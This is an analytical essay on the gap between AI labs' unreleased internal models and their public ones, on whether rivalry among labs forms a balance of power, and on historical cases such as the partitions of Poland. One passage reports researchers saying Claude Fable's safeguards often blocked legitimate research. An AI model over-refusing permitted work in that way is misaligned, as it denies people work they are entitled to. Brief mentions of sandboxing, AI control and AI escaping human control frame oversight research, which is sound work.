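# Balance of power among AI labs with hidden models, and between those labs and everyone else

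## Unreleased models and the case for safety through many rivals

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, usually called labs, build them. The three largest in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also build large models. A lab normally uses a new model internally before selling it, and some models are never sold. The internal frontier is therefore the best models a lab has and uses itself, released or not, while the public frontier is the best models an ordinary customer can use. The difference between them is the internal-public gap. It matters for a well-known hope about AI safety, that if many rivals hold AI of similar strength, none of them can dominate the rest.

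Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so researchers can state the gap between two models in index points as well as in months. A generation here means the step from one flagship model to its successor. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, but customers can use a closed model only through the vendor's service. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba launched between 9 and 18 November 2026, and all eight are closed.

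### From training to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of 18 November 2026, divides a model's path, training included, into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training takes place during research, when OpenAI confines the model to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Internal deployment removes much of this isolation, and staff may then connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the statement. An internally deployed model is already doing real work,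 which may include research on its own successor, while customers are still using an older model.

Labs sometimes give only a few chosen partners access to a model after internal use begins and before general sale. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a late June 2026 post on a blog of the forecasting group AI Futures, calls this limited external deployment. Its main example of delay is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later.

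Labs may hold back a model for safety reasons. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its own safety criteria, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Governments can also intervene. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes how the US government put export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. Labs also have a commercial reason to hold models back, which gets stronger as models improve. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that a lab would rather not give competitors a model that can speed up AI research. Labs already restrict competitors' access to released models for this reason. According to the 2026 forum essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025 because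 OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the run-up to GPT-5.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the labs are holding back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also say people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but there is some public evidence. Mills points to a mathematician at Anthropic who, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude, put forward a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Exame reports that the communities behind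 the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib say they have verified the proof. This is strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but it reveals little about what else the model can do.

The gap may also stay small. *How useful is the information you get*, a forum post on what lab employees know that outsiders do not, argues that competition makes companies release models fairly soon after training and testing them, so staff learn about new capabilities only a little earlier than anyone else. The crowded release calendar of November 2026 fits this argument, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to releases, but the four months of Claude Mythos fit it badly. A lab wants to sell its models but also to keep research tools from rivals, and which motive is stronger may well change once the tools are good enough.

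### How access falls short

Releasing a model does not by itself give outsiders the same access as a lab's own staff. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post written in late June 2026, describes five ways access can fall short and ranks them by how severe the author expects them to be. The post covers outside safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, and sets aside the public, trailing labs and governments as separate cases. The same five mechanisms can affect those groups too.

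Non-release, where a lab keeps its best model for itself or shares it only with partners such as the military or hardware suppliers, ranks first. The author gave roughly a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that practically anyone could buy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put newer flagships on sale since then, so it was not the last. The post also predicted that labs would more likely than not keep superhuman AI researchers off the general market until they had built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that forecast is still open.

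With deployment lag, the model does reach customers, but only after the lab has had it for some time. The author guesses that this lag will be three to six months in the future. A constant lag puts outsiders further behind as progress accelerates. The post illustrates this with figures from an AI Futures forecasting model for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research. In June 2028 insiders have an uplift of 2.8 and outsiders, three months behind, have about 2. In May 2029, with the same lag, insiders have 1,700 and outsiders 84, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.4 to about 20. These figures come from a scenario of extremely fast progress, and the author expects them to overstate the gap for outsiders, who mostly work in fields where AI helps less than it does in software.

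A lab can sell a model that refuses requests touching on hacking, biology or AI research while giving its own staff a version without the refusals. The author had seen no complaints about this and expected little trouble, but researchers who replied to the post disagreed. One wrote that cyber safeguards had become a huge issue for his group's work on AI control, the study of how to contain a model one does not trust. Another reported that Claude Fable had blocked conceptual research reasonably often in about five days of use. These are anecdotes, but they come from the people the post is about. Anthropic has since claimed, in figures relayed by TecAdmin, that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. It also sells Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

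The fourth mechanism is cost and rate limits, which can prevent an outsider with access to a model from running it as heavily as the lab does. The author expects prices to rise as models use more computing power. But Anthropic's latest price change was a cut. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor.

The last shortfall concerns elicitation, the techniques for getting the most out of a model. Lab employees can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own task), but most customers cannot do this with the best closed models. The author doubts that this matters much for people who only want to use a model for their work. One reply objected that it matters a great deal for people who want to study the model. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown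 University, supports the objection. In its sample of papers, researchers did almost nothing with closed models except prompt them, whereas researchers can fine-tune open-weight models and examine their internal parameters.

OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors is also limited by the difference between studying a model and using it. In November 2026 the company named four organisations that will work inside it: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo's access extends to selected unreleased models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI says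 it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. But even much better terms would only help assessors find out what a hidden model can do, and would not let a hospital or a ministry use it.

### The optimists' argument

Those who put their hopes in rivalry start from the dangers of a monopoly. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, describes a spectrum. At the unipolar end, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and uses it to watch and police everybody else. At the multipolar end, a diverse network of people, AI agents and mixtures of the two cooperates under shared rules. In between lie arrangements such as a few government projects, or a broad array of companies, nonprofits and public-interest groups. The essay does not number its premises, but the safety argument for the multipolar side runs roughly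 as follows:

1. Many actors hold AI of comparable strength.
2. An actor whose AI is comparable to that of the others can resist them.
3. So no single actor, and no single AI system that has escaped human control, can prevail over the rest.

Whether many actors hold comparable AI is a factual question, and the answer may change from year to year. The claim about resistance needs more defence. The essay supports it partly by arguing that a world run from one centre has a single point of failure, since whoever steals, corrupts or deceives the central system gets everything. If there are several centres and one fails, the others survive and can respond. The essay illustrates this with seL4, the small core of an operating system, which gives each software component only the access its task requires, so that an intruder who breaks one component does not gain the rest. The comparison is helpful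 but limited, because the designers of seL4 have proved mathematically that its components stay apart, and nobody has proved this about companies that share suppliers, staff and software.

Optimists also count on AI-enabled defence, such as using AI to find and repair software flaws before an attacker who also has AI can exploit them. The argument is most vulnerable here, because if attack is much easier than defence, an actor can have AI as good as its enemy's and still lose. The essay concedes that AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattacks could give numerous actors the means to threaten civilisation. It also concedes that a world of rivals faces a continuous risk of takeover attempts and can get stuck in "multipolar traps", where each party's self-interest leads to a result that is bad for everyone. It concludes only that multipolar futures deserve more attention than they get and may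 turn out to be the lesser evil.

Two other works rely on parts of the same reasoning but differ on who the "many actors" should be. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that public release reduces the concentration of power by giving society at large access to frontier capabilities. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes letting a handful of competing labs use each other's internal models, so that no one company gets far ahead with the most powerful model.

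The Foresight essay draws on both. Several independent labs are enough to avoid a single point of failure, but the essay's argument about testing depends on public access. It says that people tinkering with a model after broad release find problems that the company's testers missed, even after extensive work. Outsiders can't do that with a model that is never released.

### Two balances

If four labs have equally strong internal models and everyone else uses models one generation older, the optimists' argument holds for the labs. Each has AI comparable to its rivals', so each can resist the others (if defence is feasible at all) and none prevails. The argument fails for a government, a bank or a citizen because they don't have comparable AI, which is its first premise.

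Balance among the labs and balance with the public are therefore separate conditions, and either can exist without the other. The first means that no lab can impose its will on the other labs, and the second means that the labs, singly or together, cannot impose their will on governments, defenders and citizens. Four equal labs might protect outsiders from one another, but they might also ignore them or act together against them. An optimist who infers the second balance from the first must also assume that rival labs would come to the public's aid, that governments hold other kinds of power that make up for their older models, or that models one generation old are good enough for defence. Conversely, one lab could be far ahead of its rivals while a state with enough legal and physical power over it still kept it in check.

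The proposal for internal model transparency could, if it worked, put the labs on an equal footing without narrowing the gap between them and everyone else. It would require a lab that deploys a model for internal use to serve that model to researchers at other labs as well. The author would extend access mainly to those labs, and possibly to trusted evaluators, and regards disclosure to the whole public as a much heavier demand. Ordinary customers would have the same models as before. They could fall further behind the labs, since the author expects the rule to speed up AI progress in the short term by bringing lagging firms back into the race.

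In January 2025, before the current generation of hidden models, the evaluation organisation METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that highly capable models might give labs immense power, and that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use them. This concern applies even if several labs share the lead.

A gap can still benefit the public for a while. Delaney and Acharya describe the months before release as a possible "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms use the newest models to patch weaknesses before attackers can get comparable ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues for prompt release but accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The buffer only helps if the lab gives defenders access to the model during those months. If it shares the model with nobody, or only with other labs,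 the weaknesses will remain at release.

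## How far the labs are from one another and from the public

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good first measure of the gap between labs. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, so one point equals roughly three and a half weeks of progress.

### Between the leading labs

Epoch AI's scores for models released up to May 2026 show OpenAI and Google alternating in the lead. GPT-5 put OpenAI ahead on 7 August 2025, and the lead changed hands four times in the next seven months. Google took it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, OpenAI with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. GPT-5 led for almost fifteen weeks and Gemini 3.1 Pro for only two. If OpenAI's Pro versions are excluded, Gemini 3.1 Pro led for nine weeks, until GPT-5.5.

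Some of these changes were too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but Epoch's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 150.8 to 161.4. The scores are better evidence that several labs were close together than that any one was ahead. The table below compares each lab's best released model with GPT-5.5 and converts the difference into months at a rate of 15 points a year.

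| Lab | Best released model, May 2026 | Index score | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
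| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

Four American companies were thus within about two and a half months of one another, and the best Chinese models were five to seven months behind the leader. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 scores 1.1 points higher, which would add nearly a month to every gap.

A snapshot like this compares labs at different points in their release cycles. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, it was 3.6 points behind Google. Ten weeks later, Opus 4.6 was 0.6 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI launched on the same day. Any figure for how far a lab trails will be out of date after the next launch, and the labs have launched many models since May.

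A two-month lead could matter more in AI than in most industries, depending on what a lab could do with it, and benchmarks don't measure that. A more basic problem is that Epoch can only score models it can test. Its list includes Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which is marked as unreleased and has no score. If the labs were ranked by the models they use internally, the order might be quite different.

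### Inside Anthropic

Only the labs can score the models they keep to themselves, so the internal-public gap is much harder to measure. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a single company. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of materials, which also included about 15 interviews with key staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

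METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models also produced evidence about the gap. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR's overall judgement is that progress sped up by a factor of around two, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

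METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card (the technical report at launch) for its small model Haiku 5.5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September and Model 4 in September to October, and had released none of them when METR published on 5 November. With the internal models included, one can no longer argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, which thezvi points out is a possible reading of the public models alone.

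Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The chart of model scores remained in the public version. METR says its index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. METR also says growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic.

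### Five points on average

The chart shows Anthropic's public and internal models by date, with each internal model placed at the date when most employees could use it. Brinton used the chart to estimate the gap between internal and public models in *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post of 24 November 2026 arguing that labs should do their research only with released models. For each day, he subtracted the score of the best model Anthropic was offering to the public from the score of its best internal model. He covered the period from late February 2026, when staff got access to an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got access to Model 4. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Anthropic had rolled back Claude Fable. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

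Anthropic's index shares a scale with Epoch's only roughly, which matters when converting those points into months. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic combines external benchmarks with internal ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic includes more coding tasks and more agentic ones, in which a model works through many steps by itself, and that mathematics has more influence on Epoch's scores at the top end.

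The two scales behave alike in some ways. Before the recent acceleration, Anthropic's index was rising by about 15.5 points a year, close to the rate on Epoch's, so five points on either index represent about four months of progress at the old rate. At the pace METR estimated for the past year, five points take closer to two months. A given model will not get the same score on both indexes, though Claude Opus 4.6's scores are close, at about 153 on Anthropic's (read from the company's graph) and 155.3 on Epoch's.

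An average gap of 5 points on Epoch's index is less than a generation. It is about 60% of the 8.2-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched eight and a half months apart.

At its widest, though, the gap at Anthropic reached a full generation. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on Anthropic's scale, 8 points above Opus 4.6. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it, and Opus 4.6 was still its best public model until Opus 4.7 arrived nine days later. Opus 4.7 barely narrowed the gap, scoring only 0.9 points more than Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index. So Anthropic's customers were about a generation behind its staff for part of the spring. Such a gap opens when staff get a new model and narrows or closes when customers get one, so the average gap is less than a generation.

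The choice of dates also affects the average. Brinton's period begins on the day a large gap opened, so including the preceding months would probably lower the average. The period ends as Model 4 came into use, so the average excludes the gap that Model 4 created.

The calculation compares Anthropic's internal models with its own public ones, but customers can also buy from other labs. In spring 2026 OpenAI's best released model was two to three points above Anthropic's on Epoch's index. If the scales agree, the lead of Anthropic's best internal model over the best public model from any lab was smaller than Brinton's figure by about that much, at least in those months. For the industry as a whole, the figure could instead be too low, because OpenAI and Google have internal models too. If any of those was better than Anthropic's, the gap between the best hidden model and the best public one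 was larger than can be measured from Anthropic's data.

The ranking of the labs is uncertain for the same reason. In April 2026 Anthropic was behind OpenAI and Google on released models. But adding the 8-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6's score on Epoch's index gives about 163, well above GPT-5.5. This sum is crude because it combines two different scales, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows what unreleased models they had. It does show that the gain from a hidden model can be larger than the gap between first and third place among public ones.

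### Gaps in particular skills

A single overall score can hide a large difference between models in the skill that matters most. In the August 2026 Anthropic figures discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's index, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the usual range of general skills. The test results are somewhat odd, since Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview, which got 54.8%. But if the guess is right, a lab could be far ahead in AI research while the general index shows almost no gap.

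Another measure of the gap is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party tabulation, lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 17.4 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability the difference is proportionally much larger, 70 minutes against 3.1 hours. These figures support a real gap in the spring, but the uncertainty ranges overlap at both reliability levels, so its size is uncertain.

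In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff who had used both models evidently thought the newer one was a lot better, but the doubling does not measure the gap between them.

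### Models that anyone can download

The gap is wider for people who depend on open-weight models. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the index. Eight points is a full generation and would usually correspond to more than six months, so it is better to quote both figures than to derive one from the other. Individual models can differ from the average. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, about five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

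How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends a good deal on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an overall lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On a separate cybersecurity index that Epoch used, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The lag was about seven months on a test in which models reason from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture. Models that can run on a home graphics card lag further behind, although Epoch found in August 2025 that they match the frontier within a year or less.

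All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test. If Anthropic's average of 5 points is roughly typical, the best internal model is more than 10 points ahead of the best open-weight one, which is well over a generation. The cyber lag would also be longer than six to seven months if a lab had an unreleased model better at hacking than its public ones. Nobody has published a measurement of either gap between open-weight and internal models.

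The score gap may also understate how far behind open-weight developers' methods are. *How useful is the information you get* suggests that these developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model. A developer can catch up on benchmarks this way without having learned to make the same advances independently.

### Accounts from inside the labs

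In November 2026, sources told Mills of the news outlet Axios that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are "far more powerful" than the public ones. That sounds like a gap of more than 5 points, but it can be consistent with Brinton's average, which stops in late September and covers one of the two companies. The sources may also have been thinking of particular abilities, such as mathematics or AI research, where a specialised model can be much further ahead than its general score suggests. For instance, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

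The anonymous sources come from inside and outside the two companies, and some of them fear that executives will put profit before safety, which gives them a reason to stress how powerful the models are. Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so "far more powerful" must mean more powerful than today's public models. The companies addressed safety in their replies but did not estimate the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

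*How useful is the information you get* arrives at a smaller figure by a different method. Its author, an AI safety researcher outside the labs, asks how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would by working at one. His median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median among lab employees he had asked. He contrasts today's quick releases with two earlier cases. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months.

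Those cases show that hidden models are not new. They also show that "gap" can mean different things, since a model that has just finished pretraining may need months of further work before staff can use it for anything. The figure of 2.5 months is an estimate of a lead in information, for a researcher with many contacts inside the labs. Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after staff began using it, so outsiders knew a good deal about the model long before they could buy it. A bank that wants to repair its software needs the model itself, so the length of the wait matters more than what the bank has read in the meantime.

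The author expects competition to keep the lead in information small only while the labs are close together. If one company pulled clearly ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, it would feel less pressure to release, and its internal models could diverge from its products. The close race in Epoch's scores is therefore one reason to expect a small gap between internal and public models. But those scores cover released models, and a lab deciding whether it can wait to release will also care about what its rivals have in private.

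### Reasons to withhold and reasons to release

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at a frontier AI company. One question was whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company, the government or other circumstances.

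The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten participants said that a chip serving customers cannot run the lab's own experiments at the same time. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a lab would lose money by renting the chip out near its ordinary price, even if it had no rivals. In six interviews, the worry was that capabilities would spread after release, through distillation or reverse engineering, or that others would use the model irresponsibly.

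Money was also the most common reason for expecting release, mentioned in 10 interviews. Labs have to keep investors happy and show growing revenue, so a startup founder among the participants thought researchers overestimated the chances of secrecy. He estimated that a lab must raise another $20 billion a year. Seven participants expected government to intervene, in ways ranging from transparency rules to an FBI raid. Others thought that insiders would leak news of a breakthrough or that companies couldn't resist boasting about it, although neither would give customers access to the model.

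The researchers chose their small sample partly through personal networks. They invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may well have been more interested in the subject than those who did not. They also used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories for the counts on deployment. The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 participants expecting advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. That claim is broader, and someone who expected a mixture of release and secrecy could agree with it. Both figures are evidence of what researchers expected in 2025, before Anthropic held Mythos back from the public.

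Events since then have strengthened the motives both for releasing models and for withholding them. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and its new investors will expect revenue to grow. But it defended its redactions by citing the same concern about helping rivals that the participants had described. It was unwilling to publish even a description of what was making its research faster, and it has at least as much reason to withhold the model itself.

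A lab can also try to satisfy both motives. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into cheaper models for sale. The sales would bring in revenue, and rivals could copy only the cheaper models. Mills describes a related proposal, in which frontier models stay inside the companies and outsiders get some of the benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Under either arrangement, the AI available to the public could improve every few months while each lab's best model remained out of reach.

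## What "balance of power" means and whether it covers a few labs

Someone who thinks rivalry makes us safer might call the closeness of the leading labs a balance of power. Whether it is one depends on what the phrase means, and diplomats, historians and philosophers have used it to mean quite different things.

### The meanings of the phrase

The political scientist Ernst Haas reviewed the literature in *The Balance of Power* (1953) and complained that writers defined the term differently or used it without defining it. He counted eight meanings, which Šedivý lists in *Rovnováha moci*, a Czech history of the concept: any distribution of power, an even distribution, hegemony or the pursuit of it, peace through a concert of great powers, instability and war, power politics in general, a universal law of history, and a guide for policymakers. Some of these are opposites. Haas also mentions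 Raymond Garthoff's count of 250 Soviet uses of the phrase and its variants. Only 17 meant an equilibrium, 10 meant that one side was preponderant, and the rest meant the general relation or distribution of forces, even or not.

Haas also argued that the meaning depends on whether the writer intends to describe a situation, analyse it, recommend a policy or make propaganda. Andersen argues in *Genealogy of the Balance of Power* that diplomats and politicians used the phrase for more than 350 years to promote their own projects, and that scholars then adopted it as a theory without thinking much about that history. A lab that opposed regulation would have a similar reason to describe competition among labs as a balance.

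According to *Balance of Power* (2015), an entry in a lexicon of Asia-Pacific security, the political scientist Inis Claude took the phrase to mean either a situation of equilibrium or a system in which states compete to manipulate their power relationships. He complained that readers often can't tell whether a writer wants them to welcome a result or to believe that a certain mechanism will produce it. The optimists' argument about AI labs involves both, with rivalry as the mechanism and safety as the result.

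The simplest testable meaning of "balance of power" is an even distribution of capabilities. Testing for it involves listing the members of a system, measuring each member's capabilities and checking whether they are roughly equal, so the result depends on who is listed.

Lawyers and diplomats have more often used the term for an outcome. Campbell and Burns's encyclopedia article *Balance of Power* quotes a definition from international law, an equilibrium that prevents any state from becoming "sufficiently strong to enforce its will upon the rest". In a 1758 definition quoted by Šedivý, the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel similarly described an arrangement in which no power is absolutely predominant or able to lay down the law to the others. The states don't have to be equal for this, because a weak one can be safe if stronger ones would join it against an attacker.

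Definitions like Vattel's are ambiguous, though, in a way that affects the whole argument about labs. They can mean either of two things:

- No member can dominate *all* the others.
- No member can dominate *any* other.

If three strong states each dominate one weak neighbour but none can dominate the other two strong states, the statement with "all" is true and the statement with "any" is false. Even when either statement is true, several members acting together could still dominate one that could have resisted each of them alone.

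In Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the most influential modern version of the theory, states do the balancing. A state can balance internally, by building up its own economy and armed forces, or externally, by strengthening its alliance or weakening the opposing one. Waltz expects this wherever states want to survive and have no authority above them, whether or not they want a balance. David Hume had already called balancing a matter of common sense, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau developed the idea by claiming that the European balance maintained itself without anyone's help. Hume also identified a rule for states that do want a balance, which is always to join the weaker side. Šedivý notes that Britain followed this rule so faithfully, and changed allies so often, that it became known as "perfidious".

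The phrase also has a domestic meaning, and Andersen traces the diplomatic concept back to a republican tradition in English domestic politics. The best-known statement of the domestic meaning is James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed US Constitution. Madison wanted to stop any one branch of government from gradually absorbing the powers of the others by giving the people who run each branch the means and the personal motives to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also argued that each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not be able to control them through their pay.

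Taken alone, this sounds like the optimists' case for several labs, and Madison remarked that people use rival interests to make up for a lack of better motives in both private and public affairs. But he regarded such rivalry as an "auxiliary" precaution. The primary control on a government, he wrote, is its dependence on the people, and ideally he wanted the people to choose the members of every branch. He also wanted to tie each official's interest to the constitutional rights of the office, so that officials protecting their own positions would also protect the public's rights. He did not design the branches to be equal. He thought the legislature would always be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers and fortify the executive.

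In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit says that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never does. A kind master who never interferes still dominates his slave, who has to rely on the kindness continuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism describes political liberty, in this tradition, as independence from arbitrary power. The encyclopedia's entry on domination adds that domination comes in degrees, and that someone can suffer it even if nobody has total power over them. Pettit's test therefore concerns what a powerful actor could do to a weaker party that can't stop it or hold anyone to account, however many powerful actors there are.

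### What protected weaker states

The partitions of Poland are the hardest case for the view that a balance among strong states protects weaker ones. By 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire. Austria resented Russia's success, and Frederick the Great of Prussia feared that Austria would go to war over it. He arranged for all three powers to take land from Poland-Lithuania instead. Russia took 92,000 square kilometres with 1.3 million people, and Austria took 83,000 with 2.65 million. Prussia took only 36,000 with 580,000 people, but this land connected two separate parts of its territory.

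Šedivý describes the rule behind this, common in the eighteenth century, that if one great power gained territory, the others had to gain territory in compensation. Diplomats developed elaborate calculations for these exchanges, which could continue until there was nothing left to divide, as happened in Poland. Russia and Prussia took more land in 1793, they and Austria divided the rest in 1795, and there was no sovereign Polish state for the next 123 years.

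The partition preserved the balance among the three powers, since none of them gained enough to dominate the other two. That balance did little to protect Poland. In March 1790 Prussia, which wanted support against Austria or Russia, signed a mutual defence treaty with Poland. But when Russia invaded in May 1792, Prussia refused to help, saying that Poland had adopted a new constitution without consulting it. The following year Prussia took its share of the second partition. Poland's own institutions didn't protect it either, since the occupying powers pressed its parliament into approving the loss of territory.

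Even here, rivalry did prevent a single power from taking everything. Russia already had great influence over Poland before 1772, and without Prussia and Austria it might well have ended up with the whole country. For the Poles, this meant three foreign rulers instead of one. According to Šedivý, the balance in eighteenth-century theory was meant only to preserve the system and its great powers, ideally five of them, and limited war was an acceptable way to do it. Andersen notes that scholars still argue over whether a balance of power guarantees the independence of all states or only of the great ones, and Poland is good evidence for the second view.

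The Concert of Europe, the system of consultation the great powers set up after defeating Napoleon, had a better record. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, joined by France in 1818, settled disputes at conferences, and no two of them fought each other until the Crimean War of the 1850s. But they treated smaller states much as they liked. The Congress of Vienna gave the republic of Genoa to the King of Sardinia and a large part of Saxony to Prussia. In 1821 Austrian troops put down a constitutional government in Naples with the approval of Russia and Prussia. Britain objected to the principle but did not intervene.

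Belgium did much better. When the Belgians revolted against the Dutch king in 1830, the great powers recognised their independence, and in 1839 all five guaranteed the country's neutrality. The guarantee lasted until Germany broke it in 1914, and Britain then went to war. Belgian neutrality was useful to the great powers, especially Britain, which could not tolerate another great power on that coast. The Congress of Vienna had placed the free city of Cracow under the protection of Austria, Prussia and Russia, but Austria annexed it in 1846 with the consent of the other two. Britain and France protested, but neither had enough at stake there to fight.

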